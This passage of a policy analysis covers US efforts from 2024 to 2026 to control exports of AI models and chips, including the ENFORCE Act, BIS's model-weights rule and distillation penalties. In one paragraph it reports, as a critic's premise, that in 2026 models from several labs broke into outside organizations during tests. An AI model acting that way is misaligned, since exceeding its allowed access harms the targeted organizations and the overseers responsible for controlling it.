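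Rozenshtein allowed for exceptions. The government could not ban the sale of a video game just because it comes as object code, since people have a right to play it. A ban on distributing weights might similarly interfere with a right to use AI models, though he noted that most people use models over the internet without needing the weights. The First Amendment would also apply to someone who published weights as a protest against regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

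The four groups cited this argument but replied that the bill covered whole AI systems, including the source code. That is a fair reading, since the bill's definition included "any software or hardware implementation" of AI, and a BIS rule that broad would have been open to challenge under *Junger*. But BIS could have avoided most of this problem by requiring licenses only for weights.

Another dispute is whether the First Amendment protects what models write. Paradis (2024) argued in July that lawmakers' focus on AI models raised urgent First Amendment questions, at least for language models. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, has since argued that Americans have a right to receive AI outputs whatever their source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argued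 instead that a model intends nothing, so its outputs are not speech and users have no speech right to receive them. These arguments matter little for a private sale of weights to a Chinese company, but much more when the government cuts off access to a running model, especially for people inside the United States.

### Evidence that the models were dangerous

The groups argued that if a court applied the First Amendment, the government would have to show that the dangers were real and that its restrictions were narrow. They said they knew of no evidence beyond "speculative supposition" that AI appreciably increased the risk from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. They argued that AI should be compared with what people could already do using other tools, such as search engines.

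Supporters largely conceded that existing models might not yet pose a threat. The September coalition wrote as much, and based its case on models that researchers expected within a few years. Early signs of dangerous capabilities were modest. OpenAI's o1, released that month, was the first model to reach a "medium" risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the company's own tests. By early November, as Meyer reported, a Google AI agent called Big Sleep had found its first exploitable flaw in real software, the widely used database engine SQLite. The flaw was in a version that had not reached ordinary users, and Google's researchers thought a targeted conventional testing tool would probably have been at least as effective.

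The evidence on hacking is now much stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and let selected organizations use it to secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch was less sure how much the model helped in practice to find such flaws.

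The groups' objection that the dangers were speculative no longer holds for cyberattacks. Their objection that the bill was too broad is harder to answer. Its definition covered any capability that posed "a serious risk," not just hacking, and a court could have found it too broad even with good evidence about one of the dangers.

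## What became of the bill and of model controls, June 2024 to December 2026

### The defense bill attempt

The committee approved the ENFORCE Act 43 to 3, but the bill did not reach the House floor, so McCaul tried to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, and members use it to carry measures that might never get a vote alone. In June 2024 members proposed dozens of amendments to it on export controls, sanctions and foreign investment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed NDAA Amendments Could Increase Export Controls, Sanctions on China* (2024). The article described the AI amendment as bipartisan and said it would "clarify" that BIS could restrict exports of AI software to foreign adversaries. Akin Gump's *House Armed Services Approves FY25 NDAA with AI Provisions* listed the ENFORCE Act among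 the key amendments filed.

The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer on the floor. *House Report 118-551* (2024) lists the 350 it allowed on June 11, and the ENFORCE Act was not among them. The only McCaul amendment on the list called for a study of how military hospitals sterilize medical instruments. Democrats on the committee forced votes on ten motions to add other amendments, but all ten failed and none concerned the ENFORCE Act. The House therefore never voted on McCaul's ENFORCE Act amendment.

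The Rules Committee gave no reason for leaving out the ENFORCE Act. It allowed several amendments on AI, but these dealt with matters such as the Pentagon's use of language models, AI courses for the armed forces and a working group with allies. The Foundation for American Innovation later said that Meta was lobbying against the act, but that doesn't show that lobbying kept it out of the defense bill.

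In late October, the software trade group SIIA urged congressional leaders not to pass the bill, evidently thinking it still had a chance. The final defense bill became law that December without the ENFORCE Act, which lapsed when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who had cosponsored the act, then succeeded McCaul as chairman.

### BIS writes its own control on weights

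Twelve days later, on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which did much of what the sponsors had said BIS lacked clear authority to do. Most of the rule concerned chips, which would have needed a license for export to most of the world, on terms that varied by group of countries. But it also added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models.

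The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's executive order. A developer would have needed a license to send the weights of such a model abroad, with an exemption for companies based in close allied countries. The rule also applied to some models that foreign companies trained outside the United States on advanced American chips. In this respect it went further than the ENFORCE Act, whose licensing power applied only to US persons.

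The rule was narrower in other respects. It exempted open-weight models, whose developers had published the weights, whatever their size. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. And it replaced the bill's open-ended test of "serious risk" with a computing-power threshold that a developer could check. That answered SIIA's complaint that companies would not know whether they needed a license. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a smaller model trained mainly to find software flaws could have fallen below the threshold.

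BIS issued the rule under ECRA without new legislation, which weakens the sponsors' claim that the agency could not control exports of AI models, at least where a company sends a closed model's weights abroad. The rule controlled weights and not the work that Americans do for foreign laboratories, so it does not affect the sponsors' claim about US persons.

The rule shows what BIS believed its powers to be, but a court might have disagreed. Companies usually test an agency's powers by suing after it refuses them a license or fines them, and BIS never enforced the rule against anyone. A lawsuit would have been hard to win anyway, because ECRA exempts BIS from the federal law that companies ordinarily use to challenge agency rules. A challenger would probably have had to show that BIS had violated the Constitution or a specific limit in the statute. The most obvious such limit is section 1754(b)'s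 protection for informational materials, which BIS could not remove by regulation.

### Withdrawal in 2025, removal in 2026

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before the compliance date for most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes part of the pressure to protests from industry and US allies. Both objected mainly to the worldwide licensing of chips, which affected far more companies and governments than the entry for model weights.

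The announcement did not repeal the Diffusion Rule. For the next 18 months, the entry for model weights remained in the EAR, while BIS said it would not enforce the rule that had created it. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" in this period about which parts of the rule were still valid. An American lab that wanted to sell a very large closed model abroad could be fairly confident that BIS would not punish it under the rule, but its lawyers could not say the license requirement was gone.

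The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the control on model weights, 4E091, on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and stated that it had "never been enforced." BIS kept some of the old rule, including one of its license exceptions for chip manufacturing, but Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS deleted.

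The rest of the November rule covers hardware. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them by renting computers in third countries. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center abroad that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," the measure BIS uses to rate chips, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s. BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading the chips across several buildings. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

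Under this approach, BIS regulates the chip and makes the license depend on who will use it, which avoids the old question of whether a customer who uses a computer over the internet has received an export. If a data center in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its own license. The same method would not work for access to a closed model running in California, because no chip has left the United States.

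The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it wanted to keep companies in these countries from training or running advanced models on American chips. (The rule calls them "Super Intelligence" models, following an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence.") The rule put no new controls on the models themselves. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own regulation, and it suggests that the decision to focus on hardware came from above BIS.

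By then the government had used export controls on particular models, in the Anthropic cutoff of June 2026. The cutoff went well beyond what the Diffusion Rule had attempted, because it stopped people from using running models rather than just restricting transfers of their weights. But it ended too soon to settle much about the law.

Since November, an American company that wants to sell a closed model's weights to a Chinese buyer has been in nearly the same position as in spring 2024. No entry on the control list names AI models in general, so BIS would have to rely on the same case-by-case tools it had then. But after June 2026, no lab can assume that BIS will leave its models unrestricted.

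### Congress goes back to chips

Under Mast, the House Foreign Affairs Committee focused mainly on hardware. On January 21, 2026, it approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2, with one member voting present. The bill would let Congress review and block licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can already review large arms sales.

The committee's margin was almost the same as for the ENFORCE Act, but the bills differ in how they treat executive discretion. The ENFORCE Act would have given the executive branch more power and let it decide whether to use it, while the AI OVERWATCH Act would take away some of that discretion. The committee had worried in 2024 that BIS could not block a sale, but by 2026 its concern was that BIS would approve one, since the Trump administration was allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China case by case.

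In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill to the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

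The last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. On December 3 Scott signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described what the three would do:

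- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
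- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned this work.

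As of December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to include all three but had not released the text of the defense bill, and neither chamber had held a final vote. The measures could still be removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to strip a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who leads the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate, reminded Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of that campaign at a hearing on December 3 and said that Huang now claimed to support the bill.

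None of the three bills would require a license to export an AI model. Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, supports all three and summed them up as no chips for China, no equipment to make chips, and a tag on every chip that leaves the country. If they pass, Congress will have written the hardware half of the policy McCaul described in 2024 into law and left the other half to BIS.

### Penalties for copying a model

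The committee returned to AI models on April 22, 2026, when it took up the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. It approved the bill without objection. This time the members were worried about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is an ordinary research technique that developers often use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over foreign companies that do it to American models without permission. A company opens accounts, often under false names, sends the model a great many difficult questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can do this without obtaining the weights. The copy is usually weaker than the original and may lack its safeguards, but making it costs much less than developing the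 same abilities from scratch.

A license requirement of the kind in the ENFORCE Act is poorly suited to this problem, because the American company is the one being deceived. BIS might have used the bill's wording on services to make labs check their customers' identities, but a license requirement could not have stopped a customer who got past those checks by lying.

H.R. 8283 targets foreign companies responsible for distillation attacks. It would have the government publish a list of them and expose them to sanctions. The Senate's BLADE Act also penalizes foreign distillation rather than licensing American exports. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) also calls for adding the Chinese labs involved to the Entity List. The threat of penalties has limits, since Chinese labs already cannot freely buy the best American chips, and no penalty removes what a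 model has already learned. It might still deter a company that depends on American suppliers or hopes to sell in the United States.

Hansen's broader argument is less convincing. Hansen opens with the 2026 incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside organizations during tests, and presents the bill as a first step toward keeping AI under human control. Those were American companies' own models, so a law against foreign copying would not have prevented the break-ins. Hansen links the bill to safety only indirectly, arguing that slowing China down would give American developers more time to work on safety. They might not use the time that way.

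Critics of H.R. 8283 mainly object that its definition of the offense relies too heavily on whether someone broke an AI company's terms of service, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a lab could in effect widen a federal offense by changing its terms. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and they want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists, because otherwise it might just repeat American labs' accusations against their competitors.

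These are sensible changes, and the sponsors would give up little by accepting the first, since the cases that alarm them already involve large numbers of fake accounts. The White House also has reason to want a new law. Its science office, 何 reports, called foreign extraction a national security threat in a memorandum and judged existing statutes on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate against it.

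H.R. 8283 had not become law by November 15, when Hansen was urging Congress to pass it. The bill will die, as the ENFORCE Act did, if Congress does not pass it by early January. A milder bill, described in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), appeared in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter foreign distillation. Unlike penalties, this help would not depend on the government identifying the culprit.

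The importance of controlling model exports depends partly on how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most leading Chinese models have open weights and most leading American ones are closed, so this is also a fair measure of the gap between open and closed models. On that estimate, a Chinese lab that bought or stole the best American model would gain about seven months. That is a short lead to protect with a licensing system, though it could matter a great deal if the model were much better at hacking than its predecessors.

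The small gap also changed the argument over open-weight models. Americans were debating whether to restrict their own models in 2024, and by 2026 they were also debating whether to restrict Chinese ones, which American companies can download and run. Export controls can't prevent that use, because they govern what leaves the country. A ban would have to stop people in the United States from using freely available files, and would face some of the same practical and free-speech objections that civil liberties groups raised against the ENFORCE Act. A bill that advanced in Congress in early September would instead promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
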